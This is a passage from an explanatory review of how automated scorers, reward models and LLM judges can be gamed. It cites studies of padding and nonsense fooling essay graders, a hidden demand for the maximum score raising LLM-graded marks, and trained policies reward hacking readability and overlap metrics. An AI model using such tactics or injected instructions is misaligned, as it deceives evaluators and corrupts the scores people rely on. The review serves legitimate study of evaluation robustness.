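The evidence is mixed on whether newer scoring programs, which use language models that take account of words in context, handle nonsense and padding better than older ones. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested programs that score the content of short answers and found them surprisingly vulnerable to irrelevant answers and nonsense.

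*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested another short-answer grader, ACTA, with three kinds of simulated cheating. ACTA scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy for real answers, but it accepted 6.1, 18.9 and 43.5 percent of the fake answers as correct, depending on the tactic. The most successful tactic was to list as many plausible answers as possible, which could help a student who has narrowed the answer down to a few possibilities but doesn't know which is right.

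If a grader checks only whether the correct answer appears, a list that includes it will pass, even if the rest of the list contradicts it. To prevent this, the grader has to consider everything the student wrote. The researchers later trained ACTA on simulated cheating as well as real answers. This is a more direct remedy than flagging unusual essays after scoring, but it depends on anticipating the tactics.

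Repeating text, which worked on e-rater in 2001, still worked in 2025. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested an essay scorer they had made by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, on scored essays. Duplicating an essay's text raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. The model could represent meaning much better than e-rater, but it had learned to predict scores, and longer essays tend to get higher scores.

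Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got the opposite result from a system with a different design. In its test, students say how they would handle an awkward situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project. A large language model from the GPT-5 family first judges whether the answer shows relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression then combines those judgments into a score from 1 to 5, which is not supposed to depend on spelling or style.

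Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers in several ways and scored them again. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the situation made answers 77 percent longer but left the average almost unchanged. Random typing errors made little difference until they affected about a third of the characters, by which point a person would struggle to read the text.

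The Flesch-Kincaid grade of an answer also had little effect on its score. The researchers had a language model rewrite the answers at different grade levels while keeping their meaning. One answer went from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5 and scored 4.6 both times. The average score across all answers rose only from 2.89 for versions at grade 3.2 to 3.22 for versions at grade 13.2. Some of this increase may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest.

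One tactic that did help was adding a stock sentence that promised a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach, which raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28, a small effect (d = 0.16). Scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weaker answers gained more. Walsh and Ivan note that students often memorise phrases like this for such tests. The sentence describes relevant behaviour, so a judge has some reason to credit its meaning, but it does not show whether the student would know how to act on it. This problem is subtler than that of earlier programs, which gave credit for phrases such as "on the other hand" because of the words alone.

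When Walsh and Ivan matched answers with the wrong questions, the average score fell to 1.69 if the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 if it tested the same one. A weak student might therefore still gain by memorising a strong answer about collaboration and using it for any question on that skill.

These results are encouraging, but they concern one system, and both authors work for the company that runs the test. The answers averaged only 54 words, so the findings may not carry over to long essays. Walsh and Ivan also tested each alteration separately, whereas Higgins and Heilman had searched for the most effective combination. The contrast with Ravindran and Choi doesn't prove that asking a model about specific behaviour made the difference, because the two systems used different models on different kinds of writing.

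Graders based on large language models are also vulnerable to hidden instructions like those some researchers put in their manuscripts. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends testing for this vulnerability separately. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), adding a demand for the maximum score to each essay raised an unprotected grader's marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

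## Training models on formulas, word overlap and learned preference scores

People trying to fool essay-scoring software had to think of a tactic before they could test it. Reinforcement learning can find one without anyone thinking of it first, because it reinforces whatever scores well. For example, misplaced full stops can become common in a policy's writing if they happen to raise the reward. Researchers have trained models on automatic text scores since the mid-2010s, long before rubric rewards, and some also asked human readers to judge the results.

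### Rewards for matching a reference text

BLEU, for years the usual score for machine translation, compares a translation with a reference translation written by a person. It combines the shares of the translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the reference. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

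*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training translation models to imitate human translations, then refining them with reinforcement learning that rewarded word overlap. Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, Google used a related score as the reward. It is the lower of two numbers: the share of the translation's words and phrases that appear in the reference translation, and the share of the reference's that appear in the model's translation. A model therefore can't score well by translating only the easy words or by adding extra ones.

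For English to French, refining the models with reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages rated the translations from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82. This isn't evidence of harm, because the raters saw only 500 sentences and a gain of less than one BLEU point may be too small for anyone to notice. But Google doubted that the higher score meant better translations, and left reinforcement learning out of its tests on production data.

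The damage was much clearer in news summaries. For *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained one model only to imitate human summaries, one only to raise ROUGE-L, and one to do both. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
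|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-L score, but readers rated its summaries lowest. The summaries often trailed off into fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race, includes "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." In the human summary, Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Rosberg, while Button never started the race. The fragments still match many words in the human summary, and this summary's ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

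Adding imitation to the reward fixed most of this. Training a model to also assign a high probability to human summaries pushes it to write whole sentences, and the model trained on both objectives beat the one trained only on imitation in ROUGE and human ratings. Google had also kept a small weight on imitation, which may be why its translations didn't get worse.

Later work on summaries mostly found the same. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE but lowered scores on measures that use question answering to check a summary's content. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced ROUGE with a learned reward. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles and gave significantly higher marks to those from the model trained on the learned reward, although the ROUGE-trained model scored higher on ROUGE. Six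 of the ROUGE-trained model's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other model's.

A reward based on important content can be even easier to game than one based on matching words. *REVA-PO* (2026) compared BLEU and RadGraph F1 as rewards for training a model to write chest X-ray reports. RadGraph F1 extracts medical findings and the relations between them from a report and checks them against the reference. An incoherent report that strings together common medical terms can still score higher on it than a useful one. Models trained on RadGraph F1 improved on that measure but did worse on the others than models trained on BLEU, probably because BLEU rewards matching runs of several words, which requires some grammar, while listing findings does not. A rubric that only checks whether items are present could have the same weakness.

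### Rewards for readability

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, tried six mechanical edits to lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade of output from five text simplification systems. Putting a full stop at a random place in every sentence lowered the grade of one leading system's output from 5.02 to 1.42. Also replacing the longest word in each sentence with "the" lowered it to 0.16, a level for children who have barely started school.

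Adding random full stops to only a tenth of the same system's sentences still lowered its grade to 4.54, the best of the five.

Other automatic scores gave little protection against these edits. Inserting a random full stop in every sentence lowered BLEU from 0.237 to 0.195, but doing so in a tenth of the sentences lowered it only to 0.233. SARI, the standard score for simplification, compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with the changes in a human simplification. It changed by no more than 0.004 with any of the edits. Inserting "the" improved the part of SARI that counts added words, because human simplifications usually contain "the".

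SARI also needs safeguards when it serves as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) subtracted points for copying the original sentence unchanged. It also had to penalise long output, because extra words raised the chance of matching something in the reference.

Tanprasert and Kauchak applied their edits automatically after the systems had finished writing, but a model can learn similar edits during training. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model to simplify news paragraphs using a reward with several parts. They also trained versions with one part missing to see what each part contributed. Without the fluency part, a sentence about a Mars rover became "A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.. To mark." The reward included the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which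 the stray full stops had again improved. Without the part that checked content, the model raised its score by leaving out facts, and its version of the passage did not mention Mars.

The complete reward contained these risks in several ways:

- Each paragraph had a target grade, based on how much professional editors had simplified similar ones. For a paragraph at grade 10, the target was a drop of 3.1 grades, and going further earned nothing extra.
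- New words had to be more common than the ones they replaced, again by a set amount.
- For fluency, one language model measured how probable the text was. A second model kept retraining to distinguish the policy's paragraphs from real ones, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge that never changes.
- For content, another model had to fill in about 40 percent of the words in the original paragraph after seeing only the simplified one.
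- The reward dropped to zero if the result was less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times the original length, or if it named a person, place or organisation that the original did not.

Laban and colleagues multiplied the component scores instead of averaging them. If a rewrite earns 1.0 for simplicity, 0.9 for content and 0 for fluency, the average is 0.63 but the product is 0, so the model can't use short words to make up for nonsense. This avoids the weakness of e-rater's weighted average. The target also matters because the model, like an insurer that must meet a minimum Flesch score, only has to reach it.

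They also tested readers, which few developers of these systems have done. People answered questions about short news articles and had to resubmit until every answer was right. They took an average of 174 seconds with the original articles and 143 with the model's versions, or 18 percent less, and needed about the same number of attempts. Some of the difference arose because the model's versions were shorter. Readers were about 6 percent faster than expected from length alone, compared with 15 percent for versions by professional editors.

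Still, the policy seemed to have learned to satisfy the formula better than it had learned to make text easier to read. It lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of every test paragraph, but improved only 72 percent of them on Lexile, a commercial readability score that wasn't part of the reward. The professional editors lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of 87 percent of paragraphs and improved 79 percent on Lexile.

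### A formula on its own, and what replaced it

In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a degree. Their first reward was the Automated Readability Index, a formula that resembles Flesch-Kincaid but counts letters instead of syllables. The model began compressing abstracts, sometimes into a single sentence, and training repeatedly became unstable and collapsed.

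Wang and colleagues then split the formula into two separate rewards, one for common words and one for short sentences, and gave sentence length a small weight. A model trained this way reached grade 12.5, down from 15.5 before reinforcement learning. The formula-trained model, saved before it collapsed, had scored almost the same, at 12.6. But it had lowered its grade mainly by shortening its sentences, from 20.6 words to 16.4, with no significant change in how common its words were. Models trained on the two separate rewards used words 1.6 to 2.2 times as common as before. That is probably the more useful change for an abstract full of jargon, although the researchers didn't test it on readers.

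The new reward could also be gamed. Some abstracts ended with "All rights reserved" or "(show more)", short phrases of common words that have nothing to do with the science. Adding "All rights reserved." to a 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 150 syllables, for example, lowers its Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 8.7. These endings became more frequent as training went on, and when the researchers raised the weight on sentence length to 0.5, they appeared within a few hundred steps. An extra reward meant to discourage them had little effect. Wang and colleagues reported results from versions of the models saved just before the text began to deteriorate.

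Readability rewards have become popular for health information because American medical bodies recommend that patient leaflets be written at a sixth-grade level or below. Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024), in *Health Text Simplification*, worked with web pages about cancer that nurses had simplified. They combined a Flesch-Kincaid reward with one of two safeguards. One measured how similar in meaning the new text was to the original. The other, a classifier trained on the nurses' work, estimated the probability that a text had been simplified.

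With the similarity safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lowered its text to grade 7.4, but its SARI score fell from 25.2 before training to 20.4, meaning its edits became less like the nurses'. With the classifier, SARI rose to 55.0 and the grade was 8.2, slightly above the original pages' 8.1. The version with the better readability score was therefore less like expert work. Some of the classifier's advantage may have come from light editing, because the nurses themselves lowered the average grade by only about half a point.

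Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, simplify sentences to meet the formula's target without any further training. It revised each sentence up to three times, until the grade was low enough and an automatic check showed that the meaning was close enough to the original. Nurse practitioners compared the results, which averaged grade 4.8, with the human simplifications. They found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 51 percent of comparisons and the human version easier in 38 percent. They judged that the human version kept the meaning better in 55 percent and GPT-4's in 10 percent.

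Training can produce the same trade-off between readability and accuracy. In *RephQA* (2025), training with a readability reward cut the reading grade level of answers to public health questions by 41 percent on average, and a measure of their professional vocabulary by 73 percent. But the answers often became less accurate, especially when they gave facts or suggestions. An automatic accuracy measure was enough to detect this, but the reward didn't include that measure.

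Developers were still using rewards of this kind in 2026. *RLDE* (2026) describes a document editor whose reward includes Flesch Reading Ease, with penalties for edits that change the meaning too much or delete too much text. Both penalties compare the paragraph with its state just before the edit, so small losses can build up. If each edit could remove, say, 5 percent of a paragraph without a penalty, ten edits could remove about 40 percent.

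*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) rewards answers for length up to 50 words, the proportion of different words, and punctuation, and penalizes answers of fewer than five words. Fifty different words in random order, followed by a full stop, would earn the maximum reward. The reward doesn't measure medical accuracy, so the model has to retain whatever accuracy it gained in earlier training.

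### Rewards learned from human preferences

A reward model should be harder to game than a formula because it learns from people's choices between whole answers and can respond to anything that influenced those choices. But like any statistical model, it is most reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when training pushes a policy beyond that range. Having people judge thousands of answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

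The smaller model's score kept rising. The reference score rose at first and later fell, along a curve that fits a simple equation:

Reference score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Roughly, α determines how fast real quality improves at the start, and β how soon the improvement stops. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the reference score is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and returns to zero at 7.4, where the policy is no better than before training.

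Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect, without any training. The reference score then follows d × (α − βd). Gao and colleagues fitted this equation to experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Half of any gain in the score would be a gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Since quality did fall, either the errors had a different distribution or training had moved the policy towards a kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

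Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak in the reference judge's score and delayed the fall that followed. A larger policy did not overoptimise any faster. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the best quality available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. The reference judge was also a model, so the curve shows the scores of two reward models diverging and doesn't measure whether people's opinion of the outputs declined.

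Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much a policy can improve with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the possible gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit on improvement by only about 41 percent. Moving the policy further after it reaches that limit adds risk without improving quality. The equation very closely fitted experiments that used a much larger reference judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Developers can use it to decide when to stop optimizing, but they still need some independent check because its constants are unknown.

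Neither set of equations identifies what the policy is exploiting. Length is the best-known candidate. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) traced most of the reward gained in their training runs to longer answers, and found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. This is partly because people often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes with good reason. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters and leading reward models also favor lists, bold type, links and emoji. Even when biased examples made up less than 1 percent of the training data, a reward model learned a strong preference for a format, which policies could then exploit.

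Correcting for length doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The trained models' answers, judged by GPT-4, still improved and then got worse, following the curve Gao and colleagues described. A length penalty changed the balance between quality and distance from the starting model but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

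### Tactics that writers and policies share

Much of this resembles how people have gamed text metrics. Publishers split sentences to lower a grade level, candidates padded essays for e-rater, and researchers testing short-answer graders added academic vocabulary in the hope of extra marks. Policies have done all three, by inserting random full stops, writing summaries that run to the maximum length, and stringing together medical terms.

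Human writers usually stopped gaming a metric sooner, because somebody was going to read the result. No publisher could have sold a schoolbook containing "The of.. To mark." A policy is constrained only by its reward, so it can sacrifice anything the reward omits, including grammar, for a higher score. Training also finds tactics that people are unlikely to think of, such as using "All rights reserved" to raise an abstract's readability score, which the researchers noticed only by reading the output.

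A constraint seems to work best when it covers the whole text. Imitating human summaries restored the grammar that ROUGE doesn't measure, and the fluency reward in *Keep it Simple* did the same for Flesch-Kincaid. Measures aimed at a single known problem, such as the length penalty and the extra reward meant to prevent stock endings, helped less. Similarly, ETS's detector for BABEL essays caught complete nonsense, but e-rater still rewarded long, rare words. Simple limits on length or new names may still be worth having, since they take almost no compute. Laban and colleagues never trained a version without these limits, so their experiment doesn't show how much they helped.

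## What LLM judges reward: tests with altered texts

An LLM judge reads the whole answer, so it could penalise faults that a formula or a word count would miss. To test whether it does, researchers can give it altered texts or texts of known quality, without training a policy.

### Changing the surface and keeping the content

The basic experiment resembles the synonym test on e-rater. A researcher changes one surface feature of an answer, such as its length or layout, and leaves the content alone. The judge then compares the two versions, and a judge that responded only to content would call them a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combines the verdicts on many such pairs into a bias score:

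Bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the feature − share in which it picks the version without it

If a judge picks the formatted version in 80 of 100 pairs, picks the plain one in 10 and calls the other 10 ties, its bias is 0.70. A score of zero means no overall preference.

The hard part of testing judges with altered texts is keeping the content fixed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven biases. For four of them, it leaves the answer unchanged and adds a note before or after it, such as an appeal to prestige or majority opinion. Making an answer wordier or changing its emotional tone requires editing the prose, which could make the answer worse. To check for this, the researchers had six computer science students compare 500 edited answers with the originals, and three students rated each pair.

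A tougher design makes the worse answer look more attractive. For one test, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used a language model to add typeset equations, step headings and labels to wrong answers and reduce the right ones to plain text. A judge that picks the formatted answer in such a pair has made a mistake, whereas the same choice between answers with identical content shows only a preference for formatting.

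LLMBar, a benchmark that Soumik also used, similarly pairs a clearly better answer with one that is superficially attractive. Given only a minimal instruction, five judges chose correctly in 66.5 to 83.5 percent of about 200 pairs, so even the best judge was wrong or undecided about one time in six.

### Formatting, length and order

The LLM judges Soumik tested date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. To test formatting, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which marks headings, bullet points and bold type. To test length, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding facts.

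| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Headings and bullet points can help a reader, so some preference for them might be reasonable. Two people compared 30 of the formatted pairs and chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points, but an error of that size would not explain the gap between the two people and a judge that chose Markdown 97 percent of the time.

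The results on length vary more. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut off after about 40 percent. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88 percent of these pairs. Gemini and Llama may have been favouring length as much as completeness. Claude and GPT-4o did not prefer padded answers, so they were probably responding to the missing content. Claude's apparent preference for brevity is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that three of its four judges had a length bias and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

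The preference for whichever answer comes first, which earlier studies found in many judges, has shrunk the most clearly of the biases. Soumik showed each judge two identical answers, and no judge's bias towards the first exceeded 0.04.

However, a tie is easy to recognise when the two answers are identical. Soumik also had the judges assess ordinary pairs twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On LLMBar, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4 to 62.3 percent, so many of its correct verdicts had depended on the order, even though the errors no longer favoured one position overall. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text also varied widely in how much order affected them, and that extra words affected them even more.

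An answer can also include a statement that it is thorough and accurate, which, like a note about prestige, is no evidence of its quality. Walsh and Ivan tested a related addition, a stock promise of a respectful approach, in students' answers and found only a small effect. The effect of confident wording is harder to isolate, because deleting "probably" from a medical answer changes its claim and makes it less accurate if the doubt was justified.

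### Judges grading their own answers

Early studies reported that LLM judges favoured answers they had written themselves. A strong model's answers may be better, so later studies looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still does not establish self-preference, because a judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard to tell which answer is right and might pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

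The control replaces the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6 percent, only 4.9 percentage points higher than for other models' inferior answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the older method would have measured. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

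Some self-preference remained, and on AlpacaEval it was greater in the larger Qwen2.5 models. The excess was about zero or slightly negative in the three smallest models, but 9.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and 11.9 in the 32-billion one. These results cover only one model family on one dataset, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no strong correlation between a judge's capability and its self-preference. Still, there is little reason to expect the bias to disappear as judges improve.

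*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family even when grading with rubrics, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which reviews this research.

### Heilig's experiments with literary nonsense

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes how Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. Heilig began with a plain three-sentence scene in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He repeated the tests many times.

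The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plainer text. Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. Turning on their reasoning features, which let a model work through a problem before answering, did not prevent the effect. The plain scene scores at about grade 2 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, and the nonsense at about grade 15. Like e-rater with the BABEL essays, the GPT models gave high marks to text with long, rare words.

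Heilig also found that adding nonsense to arguments could make GPT's verdict on them more or less favorable, so the problem is not limited to literary taste. He warned that the effect could pass from one generation of models to the next as companies use models to judge other models' work.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that somebody at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the fix was similar to ETS's detector for BABEL essays, since later models still rated other nonsense highly.

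Unlike the tests on formatting and length, these experiments don't hold the content fixed. The last version has hardly any content left, and its wording, imagery and grammar have all changed, so the ratings cannot show which change mattered most. The starting text is also deliberately flat. A critic might fairly give its three bare sentences a low mark for literary quality, and a reader who enjoys experimental verse might prefer the version with the photons. A preference for the nonsense over good prose would be stronger evidence against the judges. The Star's account gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the preference was.

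*What is Good?* (2026) tested the reverse by removing features from literary prose. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered a DeepSeek model's quality scores only slightly, while damaging the sentence structure lowered them more than any other single change. Making all the changes at once lowered the scores by 5.6 points. A preference for rare words therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model. However, the model may have recognised some of the original works and scored them generously even after their vocabulary was simplified. A judge could also overrate ornament added to plain text without requiring it in good prose.

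Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that such text can short-circuit a model's judgment but doubted that people are "so very different". He said almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases. Experiments described in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) are good evidence of such bias in people, who found the same metaphor more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written it.

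Shevlin's comparison is fair, but the models' blind spots can still do harm. A journal's human reviewers have different tastes, and one of them may ask what a sentence means. If the journal sends every submission to the same model, a phrase that fools it once will probably fool it repeatedly. Shevlin himself gave journals' use of language models to review submissions as an example of a process that is "ripe for exploitation" when people barely supervise it.

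### Whether a rubric improves a judge's accuracy

Soumik tested a general rubric meant to direct a judge's attention to what matters. The judge gave marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then a separate overall verdict. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preferences, the rubric changed each judge's agreement with people by at most about two percentage points. On LLMBar, it cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 58.5 percent and did not significantly change the accuracy of the other judges.

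Rubrics written for a particular question can have much larger effects, in either direction. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested them on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o had written both answers in each pair, so the pairs offered no difference in house style to go by. They also used PPE, a collection of 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The figures are the percentages of pairs judged correctly:

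| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Model wrote it from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Model also saw sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined version | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

When GPT-4o judged JudgeBench answers using a rubric it had written from the question alone, its accuracy was almost 13 points lower than with no rubric, and worse than chance. Ties may be part of the reason. The judge prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher, and a short list of generic criteria will often give both answers the same total. In a mathematics problem, for example, both answers might define the variables and show each step, although only one reaches the correct result.

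Showing GPT-4o sample answers helped considerably on JudgeBench, but in the other three comparisons the judge was still slightly less accurate than with no rubric.

Shen and colleagues refined the rubrics by splitting any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met. They discarded criteria that overlapped, and any that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger one's. They then reduced the weight of criteria that tended to agree with each other. Their reasoning uses an upper limit on the judge's error rate, which falls as this ratio rises:

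Signal ratio = (weighted sum of the criteria's average signals)² ÷ variance of their combined errors

Suppose two criteria each have a signal of 0.2 and an error variance of 1, with equal weights of 1. If their errors are independent, the ratio of squared signal to error variance is 0.4² ÷ 2, or 0.08. If the second criterion nearly repeats the first, the variance of the combined errors approaches 4 and the ratio falls to 0.04, the same as for one criterion alone. A rubric that asks for clear structure in three wordings therefore gains little information from the repetition, but a simple sum counts structure three times.

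The refined rubrics did best in all four comparisons, but one step in the refinement could still let through criteria that reward surface features. This step discarded criteria that scored answers from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, above GPT-4o's, on the assumption that GPT-4o's answers were better. If GPT-4o's answers also had more headings, a criterion rewarding headings would pass this filter.

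People still seem to write better rubrics than models do. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that judges distinguished good answers from bad ones better with rubrics people had written for the specific question than with coarser rubrics or none. Without examples, models usually wrote sensible criteria, but these were generic and left out detail.

Judges can misapply even a good criterion. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled to apply the harder instruction-following criteria. Judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they reasoned explicitly.

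*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether an LLM judge's verdict depends on the criterion by reversing the criterion's meaning while leaving the conversation and answer unchanged. An answer that meets "advises seeing a doctor", for example, should fail "does not advise seeing a doctor". The test used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with answers from Gemma and Llama. The verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8 percent of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent of those with Llama.

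Some of these failures may come from flaws in the reversed criteria, which a small model wrote and the researchers only partly checked by hand. An answer can also fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions ibuprofen neither recommends it nor warns against it. But this would have to happen very often to explain such low figures. More likely, the judge often scored the answer as a whole instead of the specific criterion, in which case splitting a grade into ten criteria would mostly repeat the same overall score ten times.

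### Agreement with people

Developers usually justify a judge by how often it agrees with people. With a minimal instruction, Soumik's five judges matched the human verdict on 58 to 66 percent of the MT-Bench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 71 percent, when it was given a rubric, reasoned step by step and saw the answers in both orders. Chance agreement would have been about 36 percent, since a judge could also call a tie. The MT-Bench paper had reported agreement of more than 80 percent for GPT-4. Soumik's figures may be lower partly because his judges also had to match people's ties.

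A judge's agreement with people can improve while one of its biases gets worse. The same combination of rubric, reasoning and reversed order raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58 to 69.5 percent, but it also raised the model's bias towards Markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning without the rubric raised agreement only to 65.2 percent but lowered the bias to 0.49. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns that choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people can hide such biases.

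The wording of the instruction also affects what an LLM judge rewards. Belem and colleagues found that when Llama 3.3 70B rated readability from 0 to 100, it gave lower scores to texts with numbers and names such as *The Barber of Seville*. When it had to choose between three school levels, it responded more to scientific terms and equations. On one dataset, 81 percent of its 0-to-100 scores were one of three values.

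People's opinions are not always the right standard. On short stories, language models and untrained readers both tend to reward length and elaborate language, while experts give more weight to meaning. A judge can also match people's labels without predicting how they read, as the eye-tracking study showed for readability.

### Correcting leaderboards for length and style

Leaderboards that rank language models by win rate are meant to measure the quality of the models' answers. If the judge tends to choose answers with more Markdown, a model can raise its win rate by using more of it, even if its answers are no better. Messick called score differences of this kind construct-irrelevant variance.

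Researchers can reduce it with a statistical correction. In 2024, for example, AlpacaEval introduced length-controlled win rates. The method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from which models are competing and how much their answers differ in length. It then calculates how often each model would win if the lengths were equal:

Log-odds of winning = advantage of the model + weight × difference in length

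Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53 percent. Style control makes the same kind of adjustment but also includes counts of other features, such as headings, list items and bold phrases.

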